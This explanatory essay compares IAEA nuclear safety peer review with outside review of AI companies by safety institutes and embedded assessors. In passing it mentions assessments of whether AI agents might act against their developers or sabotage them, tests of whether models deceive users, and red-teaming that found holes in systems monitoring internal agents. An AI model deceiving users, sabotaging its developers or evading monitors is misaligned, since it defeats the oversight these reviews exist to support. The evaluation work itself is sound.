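# Nuclear Soft Peer Review as a Model for International AI Safety Cooperation

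## How international nuclear safety review works and why it is proposed for AI

In an international nuclear safety review, experts from several countries examine a nuclear power plant, or the national regulator that oversees such plants, and advise on how to improve safety. The main organiser is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, which began work in 1957 as an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system. The review is soft because it happens only with the consent of the country concerned and ends in advice, without orders or penalties. Binding power over nuclear safety lies with each country's regulator, which licenses and inspects the operators that run nuclear plants and can sanction them. Operators are responsible for the safety of their plants.

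Since 2023, public figures have cited the IAEA as a model for governing artificial intelligence (AI). In June of that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed to it when he called for guardrails on a "very dangerous technology", and shortly afterwards the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed an AI watchdog that would act like the IAEA. *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from the Singapore school RSIS, describes both statements. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and judges nuclear models to be dominant among proposals that address global catastrophic risks.

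### The IAEA's two jobs

"An IAEA for AI" can mean two different things, because the IAEA does two jobs. One is to run safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept these checks on all their nuclear activities. IAEA inspectors visit the facilities, compare the state's records with the uranium and plutonium actually there, and read instruments the IAEA has installed. If they find a breach, the matter can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states, and from there to the UN Security Council.

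The IAEA's other job is safety, which means preventing accidents and radiation harm. It writes safety standards and sends review teams to states that request a review. The standards bind the IAEA's own operations and projects that receive its assistance. Otherwise, a state may adopt them into law, use parts of them or not use them at all.

Calls for an AI watchdog bring to mind nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors check whether a state is hiding something or breaking a promise, and violations can be referred to the Security Council. Many of the proposals in Hatz's review also resemble safeguards, treating advanced computer chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium and looking for ways to control their supply. A nuclear safety review team instead accepts the plant's declared purpose and assesses how well its staff run it. Much of what worries governments about AI companies is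 also how well they are run, including whether they test their models properly, keep them secure and notice when something goes wrong.

### From international ownership to invited missions

The earliest plans for nuclear energy went far beyond review. In 1946 a US government working paper, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, proposed a supranational authority that would own and manage all "dangerous atomic activities" and leave the safe ones to national and private bodies. Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, turned the idea into a formal proposal that June. According to Washington's *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, the Soviet Union rejected it and offered a ban on atomic weapons instead, which the United States rejected. Hatz cites research concluding that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American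 dominance.

The IAEA grew out of a more modest idea that President Eisenhower put to the United Nations in December 1953, but its founders gave it strong powers over safety on paper. Under the IAEA Statute, the founding treaty that 81 nations approved in 1956, inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data" in projects that the IAEA assists. They may check whether a state is diverting material to military use and whether it is observing the IAEA's health and safety measures. A breach of either kind can go to the Board and on to the Security Council. Safety review is therefore soft because of how states and IAEA officials later used the treaty, not because of the treaty's terms.

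The Board set out how safety inspection would work in *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (IAEA, March 1960). A state that wanted assistance had to describe the planned operation and the safety standards it proposed to follow, and the IAEA would decide whether those standards were good enough. If the operation involved more than a set quantity of radioactive material, or could expose a person to more than 3 rem (a unit of radiation dose) in 13 weeks, the IAEA could inspect it up to twice a year. It could also inspect whenever the Board specifically instructed it to, and after a major incident, which the Board defined as a dose above 12 rem or a fault that might cause one. The state had to report a major incident within 48 hours. These powers applied only where the IAEA had supplied something, and the Director General had to arrange every inspection with the state concerned.

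The IAEA hardly ever used its safety inspection rights. Fischer, a senior IAEA official from 1957 to 1981, records in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the agency never formally appointed a safety inspector. Staff from its health and safety division apparently made a few ad hoc inspections in the early 1960s, and Washington found that no uninvited safety inspection ever took place. Part of the reason is that the inspection rights were tied to the agency's assistance. The founders assumed that the IAEA would store and transport large amounts of nuclear material and that its standards would spread along with this help. It never supplied material on that scale, so its inspection rights stayed limited too. Once it had delivered its help, it also had little left to withhold.

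IAEA officials were also cautious. They feared that if they took charge of safety measures, people would hold the agency morally or even legally responsible for an accident. Over the years, the Board and staff came to think that a government's own interest in running a small reactor safely was a sufficient guarantee. The Board had meanwhile decided to keep safeguards inspection separate from safety work. The IAEA's *Agency Safeguards* (1960) shows that the Board passed its safeguards resolution in April 1960, a week after it approved the safety measures. From then on, safeguards developed a staff of inspectors and, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a legal duty on states to admit them, while safety work had neither.

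Review by invitation was growing at the same time. In 1960, the year of the inspection rules, the IAEA arranged an international evaluation of DIORIT, a Swiss research reactor, and many more evaluations followed. In February 1976 the Board brought the rules into line with actual practice, replacing routine inspections with advisory "safety missions" carried out with the state's agreement. Fischer describes this as the IAEA waiving a right that its Statute had given it. The 1976 text still allowed missions at the IAEA's own initiative, but by 1997, when Washington wrote, the IAEA had not launched any.

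### Why states resisted compulsory review

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and in April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. After Chernobyl, Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory safety standards that inspectors would verify. They expected binding rules to reduce the risk of accidents and make countries more open about what they required of their plants. Austria and West Germany suggested the safeguards system or the OSART, the IAEA's existing review of working plants, as a possible template. The proposals failed. According to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report to the US Congress by its General Accounting Office (GAO), many member states, including the United States, objected mainly that a mandatory regime would infringe their sovereignty, cost too much and bring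 doubtful benefits.

Sovereignty was the oldest of these objections. The IAEA's Statute requires it to respect the sovereign rights of states, and until Three Mile Island few accidents had threatened anyone across a border, so governments could treat safety as a domestic matter. Chernobyl showed that an accident could harm other countries, but governments still held the power to license reactors and were not willing to share it.

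Opponents of binding international safety standards and inspections also had a technical argument. Plants differ by country and age, and an old plant may not be able to meet a new standard at any reasonable price. Operators can often make up for a weak design with stricter procedures, so engineers preferred to judge each departure from a standard on its merits. Remote sites and containment buildings can also multiply a plant's capital cost, which poorer countries weighed against their need for electricity. Inspections would have drawn on a tight IAEA budget. Some states without nuclear power worried that a larger safety programme would reduce their technical assistance, and others worried that it would reduce funding for safeguards. Industry wanted confidentiality, and its expectations varied by country.

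The fear that negotiators would settle on the "lowest common denominator" also comes up in discussions of AI rules. On this view, states with strong regulators and states with weak ones can agree only on what the weakest already do, and the resulting rule makes the stronger regulators look excessive. Since a binding minimum does not forbid anyone to do more, the argument depends on the prediction that governments and companies will treat the minimum as a target. The three proposing states predicted the opposite. Evidence from the voluntary standards does not settle the question. In a 1983 IAEA survey, only nine countries reported that they had officially endorsed the standards or used them as a regulatory requirement, while another 19 used them as a source of information. Yet when 47 states answered a questionnaire in 1987, the basic concepts and functions of their regulators generally matched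 the IAEA's recommendations. Governments supplied these answers themselves, and the answers do not show whether the IAEA had influenced anyone or had only written down what regulators were already doing.

States accepted more reviews, but still only by invitation. Fischer noticed that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance while things went well and gave it a larger role after an accident. States later added a treaty, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which they report on their plants and question one another's reports.

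### The steps of a review

A review that has no power to compel has to work through professional reputation. In Washington's general account of peer review, a group of equals forms, and pressure from colleagues and public scrutiny then discourage its members from falling short. IAEA teams compare a plant with accepted international practice and help its staff close the gap, but they do not check legal compliance.

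A review starts when a government asks the IAEA to review a particular facility. IAEA staff meet the regulator and the plant's managers, then recruit experts from other countries. IAEA staff make up about a third of a typical team, and the rest often come from other plants or regulators. The pool of experts is so small that most of them know one another. In November 1996, an IAEA lawyer told Washington that no state had ever refused a nominated expert. In some types of review, the plant first assesses itself, asking, for example, why an event happened and why nobody prevented it. On site, the team reads documents, watches people work and interviews them, and discusses its conclusions with the operators before it reports. In reviews of national regulators, which the IAEA calls IRRS missions, the report contains recommendations, suggestions and examples of good practice, according to World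 Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024).

| Step | What happens in a nuclear safety review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The IAEA publishes principles, requirements and guides | Each state, which may adopt them or not |
| Self-assessment | The plant or regulator examines its own practice, often before the team arrives | The plant or regulator |
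| Invitation | A government asks for a review | The government |
| Visiting peers | Foreign experts and IAEA staff spend one to three weeks on site | The IAEA chooses the team; the state can object |
| Findings | The team writes down what to improve and what others could copy | The team; the state decides whether to act |
| Publication | The government receives the report, which the public may or may not see | Mainly the government |
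| Follow-up | A later mission checks what has changed | The government, by inviting the team back |

The right-hand column shows how much of the process the country under review controls. Review teams have sometimes advised that it would be imprudent to keep a reactor running without safety improvements, but the decision was still the state's.

Critics have concentrated on the last two steps. Some observers thought that states ignored many recommendations because they wanted a clean bill of health from the review. Suggested remedies included having the IAEA refuse to start a review unless the state agreed to let the team return in a year or two, and publicly naming poor performers. Early reports from plant reviews were confidential, but from 1988 the IAEA compiled the good practices its teams had seen, and it built a database of the results of reviews from 1991 onwards. Washington thought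 that a visible record might push plants to act on their recommendations. She also saw that it might stop them from asking for reviews at all, and the IAEA could not review a plant without an invitation.

### The counterparts in AI

Applying this process to AI requires parties to be reviewed, standards to review them against, and an organization to send the reviewers. All three have at least a rough counterpart in AI.

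A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, do research and carry out many other tasks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known examples. In the nuclear comparison, the developer corresponds to the nuclear operator because it runs the technology, knows it best and can change it. The comparison is weaker for regulators, because a nuclear operator needs a licence before it starts a reactor, while few countries have an authority that licenses AI models in a similar way.

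A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which stronger protections become necessary. The company tests its models as it develops them. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to tighten security around it, restrict its use or hold it back. (Developers often call these protections "safeguards", a usage unrelated to the IAEA's.) A framework serves partly as a safety standard, but each company writes its own and can change it.

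An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain set up the first in 2023, and several other governments followed. Some have since dropped "safety" from their names, including Britain's, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institutes cooperate through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They are in much the same position as the IAEA's safety staff. They have technical experts and government backing, and they can generally examine a company's internal work because the company agrees to it.

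That shared position is the main reason to look at soft review for AI, because nuclear reviewers' experience shows what can be done without a right of entry. The two technologies also share a political problem. Chernobyl's fallout reached countries that had no power to regulate the plant, and an AI model built and tested in one country can likewise harm people in another. The RSIS commentary's lessons from the IAEA concern the cooperative side of the agency's work, in which it shares information and builds expertise in less advanced countries, although Altman and Guterres had talked of guardrails and a watchdog.

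Hatz argues that comparing the two fields can be useful even where they differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a lesson too. Four differences matter most for safety review. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments created nuclear technology and still license nuclear plants. AI models gain new capabilities within months, while a reactor runs for decades on a design that changes slowly. A nuclear plant is a large building at a known address, but people can copy an AI model and run it in many places at once. Experts also disagree about which AI hazards are serious and how to measure them, whereas in 1960 the IAEA could define a major incident by a radiation dose in rem.

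## Who invites the reviewers into nuclear plants and AI companies

Governments invite safety reviewers into nuclear plants, whereas AI companies mostly invite reviewers themselves. Whoever invites the reviewers has a large say in who they are, what they see and what the public learns. The clearest nuclear example of a government invitation is the IAEA's Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) mission.

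### How an OSART mission works

A state requests a mission by letter, which should reach the IAEA's head of nuclear safety and security 18 to 24 months before the visit, according to the IAEA brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*. The utility, the plant or the regulator must then confirm that it will pay. When Washington wrote in 1997, industrial countries often paid the whole cost of a review, while developing countries paid only local expenses. Some states complained about the expense, and about translating documents into English and assigning staff to the visitors. These burdens may have led them to ask for fewer missions.

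About a year before the visit, two IAEA staff spend two to four days at the plant and agree with its managers what the team will review. Reviews of working plants normally cover ten subjects, including leadership, training, maintenance, radiation protection and emergency preparedness. Others are optional, such as the plant's plans for running a reactor beyond its original lifetime. The review doesn't cover security, but reviewers who come across a security problem can tell the plant manager. The plant assesses itself against the IAEA's standards, and at least a month before the visit it sends the team documents on its organisation, working practices and safety performance. It names a senior employee for each subject to answer questions. It also names one to attend the team's meetings and clear up misunderstandings.

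An IAEA leader and deputy run the team, which has up to 16 reviewers and up to three observers from plants that expect to host a mission. Reviewers need at least ten years in the nuclear field and five as supervisors, according to the IAEA's *How to OSART* (2023), and nobody on the team may be a national of the host country. Most reviewers work at other nuclear plants, so they know what a weak maintenance programme looks like, and some can expect a mission at their own plant one day.

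The visit normally lasts three weeks. The team spends the first two days on training, the formal opening and a plant tour. The review then runs to the end of the second week, with more than half of it spent observing work in the field. Reviewers look at whether workers follow written procedures, how managers supervise and check the work, and what condition the plant is in. They compare notes at the end of each day, group similar facts together and look for the weakness behind them. The team leader briefs the plant manager daily. In the third week the team agrees on its conclusions, goes through them with plant staff and presents them at a closing meeting.

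The team can make three kinds of finding. A recommendation is an improvement the plant should make, a suggestion is an opportunity to do better, and a good practice is something outstanding that other plants could copy. The team has to link every recommendation and suggestion to a specific requirement in the IAEA's safety standards, which limits the influence of reviewers' personal taste. The team does not give the plant an overall mark.

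The South Korean government invited an IAEA mission to Shin Kori 2, a reactor that began commercial operation in 2012. Experts from China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States spent 16 days there in November 2026. The team recommended changes to the plant's industrial safety arrangements and to how it stops contamination from spreading, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026). It also identified good practices, including a virtual training system in which control-room and field operators rehearse realistic scenarios together. These findings concern how people do their jobs more than how a reactor works. A visiting team could examine an AI developer similarly, for instance by checking whether its staff carry out the tests that its safety framework requires.

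The plant receives the team's notes at the closing meeting, and the plant and its regulator can comment before the IAEA finalises the report. For the first 90 days, only the IAEA, the utility and the regulator receive the final version. The report then becomes available unless the host country asks to keep it restricted, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*. Many hosts post the reports on their websites.

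About 18 months after the mission, three to five members of the team return for a week. They grade the plant's response to each recommendation and suggestion as "issue resolved", "satisfactory progress to date" or "insufficient progress to date". An issue counts as resolved only if the plant has dealt with its root cause, not just the examples the team saw.

### Demand and results

Demand for OSART missions has risen after accidents. Washington counts 13 missions from 1983 to 1986 and 10 in 1987 alone. By the end of 1987, governments had asked for another 12 to 15 in 1988, and the IAEA was soon conducting at least one a month. The IAEA also reports that states asked for missions more often after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Fischer saw the same pattern in governments' wider dealings with the agency.

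By May 2022 the IAEA had carried out 213 missions to 119 plants in 37 countries, along with 156 follow-up visits. France had hosted 34 of the missions and India one. The United States, which has more reactors than any other country, had hosted nine. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) lists four full missions and six follow-ups from July 2024 to June 2025. One of the full missions was to a Chinese plant that was not yet operating. The IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* also lists a mission to the Russian plant at Novovoronezh in January 2025, which would make six missions in the year, about half the rate of the late 1980s.

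The IAEA's main evidence that plants act on its advice comes from 35 follow-up visits between 2012 and 2018. Plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on more than 95% of the issues, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. This is a good result for a process that cannot punish anyone, but the figure includes unfinished work and covers only plants whose governments asked for a review and then let the team back in. Some of the people who grade a plant's response were also on the team that wrote the findings. The IAEA did not compare these plants with similar ones that had no review, so some of the improvements might have happened anyway. The number of resolved issues also doesn't measure how far the risk of an accident fell.

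At Rosenergoatom, the Russian state company that runs the country's nuclear plants, a follow-up team found significant progress but wanted more work on two findings from 2018. These concerned eliminating severe injuries and deaths, and guidelines for managing severe accidents, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosenergoatom improves operational safety, says IAEA*. In Belarus, a team reviewed the new Ostrovets plant in 2019, before it started up, and the follow-up came a year after the first reactor began operating, according to World Nuclear News' *International team notes improvements at Ostrovets*. Belarus could start the reactor without waiting for the reviewers' verdict, because only its own regulator could have stopped it.

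### Reviewers inside AI companies

The AI arrangements grew out of reviews of company documents. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks, published a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025. In early 2026 it ran a broader assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside AI companies might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons towards an answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from cuts marked in the text, the companies removed nothing important to the reviewers' conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge whether the missing text matters without revealing it.

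METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the danger of catastrophe from models that automate research and development. It saw five passages that Anthropic left out of the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In May, METR (2026) published its original review together with an updated one, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, and an appendix describing how the two differed. In this respect METR was more open than the IAEA, whose OSART teams also take comments on their drafts but show outsiders only the finished report.

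In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who supervise large banks from inside. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. The comparison with bank examiners fits the daily work better than the legal position, because they belong to public authorities that can compel a bank to admit them, while METR's staff work inside Anthropic by agreement.

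In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors, or outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is a British group known for testing whether models deceive their users, and Transluce and Goodfire are American organisations that study how models behave and what happens inside them. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Asking for a delay seems milder than a host government's power to keep an OSART report restricted, but time matters more in AI, because a finding published some months late may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

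A standing presence suits AI better than a mission every few years, because a team that needed 18 months' notice would arrive to find different models from those it had prepared to examine. Embedded assessors can follow a model from training to release, and they can also see work that never becomes a product. However, they have no equivalent of the IAEA's safety standards. An OSART reviewer has to cite the requirement a plant falls short of, but embedded assessors work from the company's own framework, the agreed scope and professional judgement.

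The British AI Security Institute tests American companies' most advanced models with their consent, which is the nearest AI counterpart to a visit by foreign experts. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reports its tests of two OpenAI models. The institute tested them with their safeguards switched off, which members of the public cannot do. It concluded that the results supported the "Critical" rating for hacking ability that OpenAI had given both models. In nuclear terms, a foreign public body checked an operator's own hazard assessment without needing an invitation from the operator's government.

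| Who decides | OSART mission | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | British institute testing American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or company | Agrees the scope and prepares the documents | Grants access to six METR staff | Agrees a scope with each assessor | Provides access to the model |
| Home regulator | Comments on the draft; can use its own powers to act on the findings | No licensing regulator | No licensing regulator | No licensing regulator |
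| Home state | Requests the mission | No formal role | No formal role | Makes no request, but can restrict exports |
| Foreign reviewer | IAEA team without host-country nationals | None, since METR is American | Apollo Research is British; the others are American | A British government body |
| Publication | After 90 days, unless the host country objects | METR reports; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Assessors report; OpenAI can redact and ask for delay | The institute publishes its results |

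### Private owners and public licences

Private ownership probably does not explain the empty cells in the regulator's row. Companies have secrets and shareholders to protect, but many nuclear operators are private companies too, and they have still let foreign reviewers in. World Nuclear News' *IAEA sees commitment to safety at Kansai's Mihama unit 3* (2026) describes a return visit to a Japanese reactor, completed in November 2026, in which an IAEA team checked the response to a 2024 mission on the reactor's long-term operation. The plant belongs to Kansai Electric Power, which is listed on the Tokyo stock exchange. The United States, where private companies run most reactors, had hosted nine OSART missions by 2019.

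Kansai Electric differs from Anthropic or OpenAI because it needs a licence to run its reactors. Washington explains that national authorities control nuclear safety partly by setting conditions when they grant, amend, extend or renew an operating licence. The regulator receives the IAEA team's report and can turn a recommendation into a requirement. A plant manager who ignores the advice may therefore hear it again from the regulator, which can shut the plant. Because the government already answers for the plant's safety through the licence, it is also the natural party to send the letter of invitation. A utility cannot move its reactor to another country to escape a regulator's demand.

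By contrast, when METR finds a weakness at Anthropic, it can tell the company and, within the agreed terms, the public, but no regulator can withdraw Anthropic's permission to run the model. The lack of a licensing requirement explains more of the difference from nuclear plants than private ownership does.

Competition does make this kind of review harder for AI companies. Most OSART reviewers work at other nuclear plants, so an equivalent AI team would have, for example, Google engineers reviewing Anthropic. An AI company could lose its advantage if a rival learned how it trains its models, whereas a utility loses little if a foreign visitor learns how it trains operators or maintains pumps. Anthropic and OpenAI have avoided the problem by inviting nonprofits and specialist research firms. These assessors may be better at testing models than a rival's staff would be, but they have not had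 to run a frontier developer under commercial pressure, and they have no laboratory of their own where they could adopt the good practices they see.

### How a home government can open or close the door

The United States is home to most of the companies that AI reviewers want to visit, and in 2026 its government showed that it could both widen and cut off access to their models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing system. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model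 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), published by the American legal publication Lawfare, gives this account and concludes that the United States now has a de facto licensing system for AI models.

The episode matters for international review because export controls can apply to foreign testers as well as foreign customers. If Washington decided that a model's abilities were too sensitive to share, a British institute could lose access even if the company wanted the test to go ahead. The home state's consent, which OSART makes explicit through its letter, therefore matters in AI too, because the state can block a review.

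The American government can now also take a model off the market, which gives it something like the power that gives weight to advice in the nuclear system. But nuclear operators know the conditions of their licences in advance, while in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). A company cannot easily prepare for a test without knowing the criteria, and foreign governments cannot judge whether the American tests cover the risks that worry them.

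The White House has meanwhile asked companies to admit outsiders. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the minimum standards are settled. An OSART team, by contrast, works from published standards, and the operator assesses itself against them before the team arrives.

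### Options for an invitation

Invitations from companies already work, and they have given reviewers deep access quickly. They also let the company choose who examines it. An assessor that depends on continued access for its research and reputation has a reason to soften its conclusions, and the company may prefer assessors who are easy to work with. This is what capture usually means, and it can happen without dishonesty on either side. METR's record shows that an invited assessor can still report problems. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. But one frank report does not show what would happen if an assessor advised against releasing a valuable model.

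The IAEA programme has the same weakness in a milder form. The host often pays, agrees the scope and may refuse to have the team back. The programme reduces the danger by letting the agency choose the reviewers and by excluding the host's own nationals. AI companies could copy the first rule without any new law by letting a third party pick the assessors from a list. They could also agree in advance how long the assessors will have access, so that a critical report would not risk ending it early.

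An invitation from the home government would bring the process closer to an OSART mission. A government can ask for a review of every developer on its territory, including those that would never volunteer, and its regulator or safety institute can follow up the findings. It may also bring in reviewers whom a company would not think of asking. The team at Shin Kori 2 included both Chinese and American experts. Safety review has also continued between states in open dispute. During the war in Ukraine, the mission to Russia's Novovoronezh plant included British, French, Chinese and Iranian specialists, according to Atom Media's *An OSART Mission Begins at Novovoronezh NPP to Assess Operational Safet*, a press release from the Russian nuclear industry.

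An American government is unlikely to give Chinese experts the same freedom inside OpenAI. OSART missions leave security out, and the power plant routines they review have little military use, whereas the methods used to train a leading AI model could greatly help a rival state. Home governments also want their own companies to succeed and may prefer to keep embarrassing findings quiet. A mission that looked at how a company manages safety, including who can stop a release and whether staff report problems, would reveal much less than one with access to the models, but it would miss technical faults that only testing can find. Foreign review by government invitation is therefore most plausible for management practices, with close allies doing the technical work.

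Governments could also make review a condition of market access, so that a company would have to admit approved reviewers before selling its model in their territory. This would reach foreign developers that their home states protect, and the European Union already has legal powers over companies that offer general-purpose models there. But review would no longer be soft. The United States, which opposed compulsory nuclear review after Chernobyl partly on grounds of sovereignty, might object just as strongly to a foreign condition on its companies. A company could also keep a model out of that market. The condition would not apply to models that nobody sells, and the agents that METR assessed in early 2026 were working inside the companies.

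The industry could instead review itself. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after Three Mile Island, and operators around the world created the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after Chernobyl. Both send experts from member companies to examine other members' plants. Operators had a commercial reason to care about their competitors' safety, because the public did not distinguish carefully between different companies' reactors. Washington records that American utilities cancelled or indefinitely deferred more than 100 planned reactors, and that Austria, Denmark and Ireland gave up nuclear power entirely. The accidents were not the only cause, since the last new American order came in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. Still, many in the industry believed public opposition would hold back its growth until governments could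 offer convincing assurances about safety.

AI companies may not feel the same pressure. A serious failure by one developer might bring stricter rules for all of them, but it might also send its customers to a rival. Industry review also offers the least public accountability. WANO keeps its plant reviews confidential among its members, which encourages frankness but means outsiders have to trust the result. Even inside the industry, lessons do not spread automatically. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) reports that nobody had systematically collected what new plants learned from reviews before start-up, and that plant managers lacked practical guidance on preparing for them, although the IAEA and WANO had been running reviews for decades. Separate confidential agreements between AI companies and their assessors could leave the same gap unless someone is responsible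 for comparing the findings.

Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, is a further obstacle for AI. Most American utilities had their own service territories when they began reviewing one another, so they competed for few customers. AI developers compete directly. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The Associated Press reported the dispute in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed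 a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Companies could lower the legal risk by having an independent body run the reviews and share safety findings but not prices, release plans or training methods. An agreement to delay a model would be much harder to defend than an exchange of test procedures.

For now, reviewers get the best access when companies consent, but governments have the authority to make advice hard to ignore. A review could combine both if the home government's safety institute made a standing request for it, chose the assessors and set the terms of publication, while the company agreed to the practical details. The minimum standards due under the White House Accord in January 2027 are an early chance to set some of these terms. They could give each auditor a fixed period of access,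 require a return visit, and require the main findings to be published after a set time unless the government gave a reason to withhold them.

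## Reviews of nuclear regulators and the network of AI safety institutes

If a government's AI safety institute chooses the assessors who examine AI companies, outsiders need a way to judge whether the institute does its own job well. Nuclear regulators face the same problem, because people have little reason to trust a licence if the authority that issued it is understaffed or too close to the industry. The IAEA addresses this through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), in which senior regulators from several countries examine another country's regulator and the laws behind it. The AI safety institutes also have a network, but its members have so far worked on shared testing methods rather than reviewing one another.

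### How an IRRS mission works

The IAEA launched the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) in 2006 by merging older, separate reviews of regulators, radiation sources, transport and emergency preparedness. France hosted the first full mission that year. *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), the IAEA's report on an early mission, describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit". The service is meant to help regulators learn from one another, and it allows for differences in how countries organise regulation.

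A government asks for a mission and agrees with the IAEA which facilities and activities it will cover. The regulator then assesses itself with an IAEA method and a software tool called eSARIS, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS)*. The self-assessment questions come from the IAEA's requirements for governments and regulators. When Japan hosted its mission in 2007, the requirements were that a regulator be "effectively independent" of any body that promotes nuclear technology and have the power to enter a site at any time, demand information that a company regards as proprietary, and suspend or revoke a licence. The self-assessment gives the regulator's staff a reason to look for gaps before the reviewers arrive and gives the reviewers claims to check.

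Reviewers divide the work into modules. The first four cover the government's responsibilities, international cooperation, the regulator's functions and independence, and its management. Modules 5 to 9 cover what the IAEA calls the core regulatory processes: authorisation (granting licences), review and assessment (checking an operator's safety case), inspection, enforcement, and regulations and guides. The IAEA chose this modular design because legal systems vary between countries, and a state can leave out parts that do not concern it.

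In Japan's case, three outside experts and two IAEA staff visited Tokyo four months before the main mission. They went through the self-assessment with eight teams of Japanese officials, one for each module, and drew up a list of policy questions for the main visit. They wanted the reviewers to have "sufficient contact with reality", so they planned meetings with plant operators and other outside bodies as well as with the regulator. During the main mission, the team interviewed staff, read documents and watched Japanese inspectors at work in a power plant.

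IRRS teams make the same kinds of findings as OSART teams and tie them to IAEA requirements in the same way. The IAEA warns readers not to compare the number of findings between countries. The warning is fair because missions differ in scope, but it leaves the public without the simplest way to spot a weak regulator. Japan received draft notes on the last day of its 2007 mission and the final report almost six months later. The IAEA encourages hosts to invite a follow-up mission within four years.

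### Missions to Ireland and to the IAEA itself

Ireland, which has no nuclear power plants, hosted an IRRS mission in January 2026. Most of the review's modules still apply because Ireland must license and inspect the radiation sources used in its hospitals, laboratories and factories. The European Union also requires its members to undergo a peer review every ten years, and IRRS has become their "preferred choice" for meeting this requirement, according to NucNet's *The key role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*. Reviewing a regulator can therefore be worthwhile even in a country without nuclear power, and the same may be true of AI safety institutes in countries without a frontier developer.

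The IAEA has also used the service to review itself. It uses radiation in its laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco, and a regulator on its own staff oversees that work. In 2023 its Director General, Rafael Grossi, asked for a review of this regulator, and the mission took place in autumn 2024. World Nuclear News lists ten senior regulators on the team, from countries including Canada, Qatar and Zimbabwe. Two IAEA staff members also took part, so the agency had some role in its own review.

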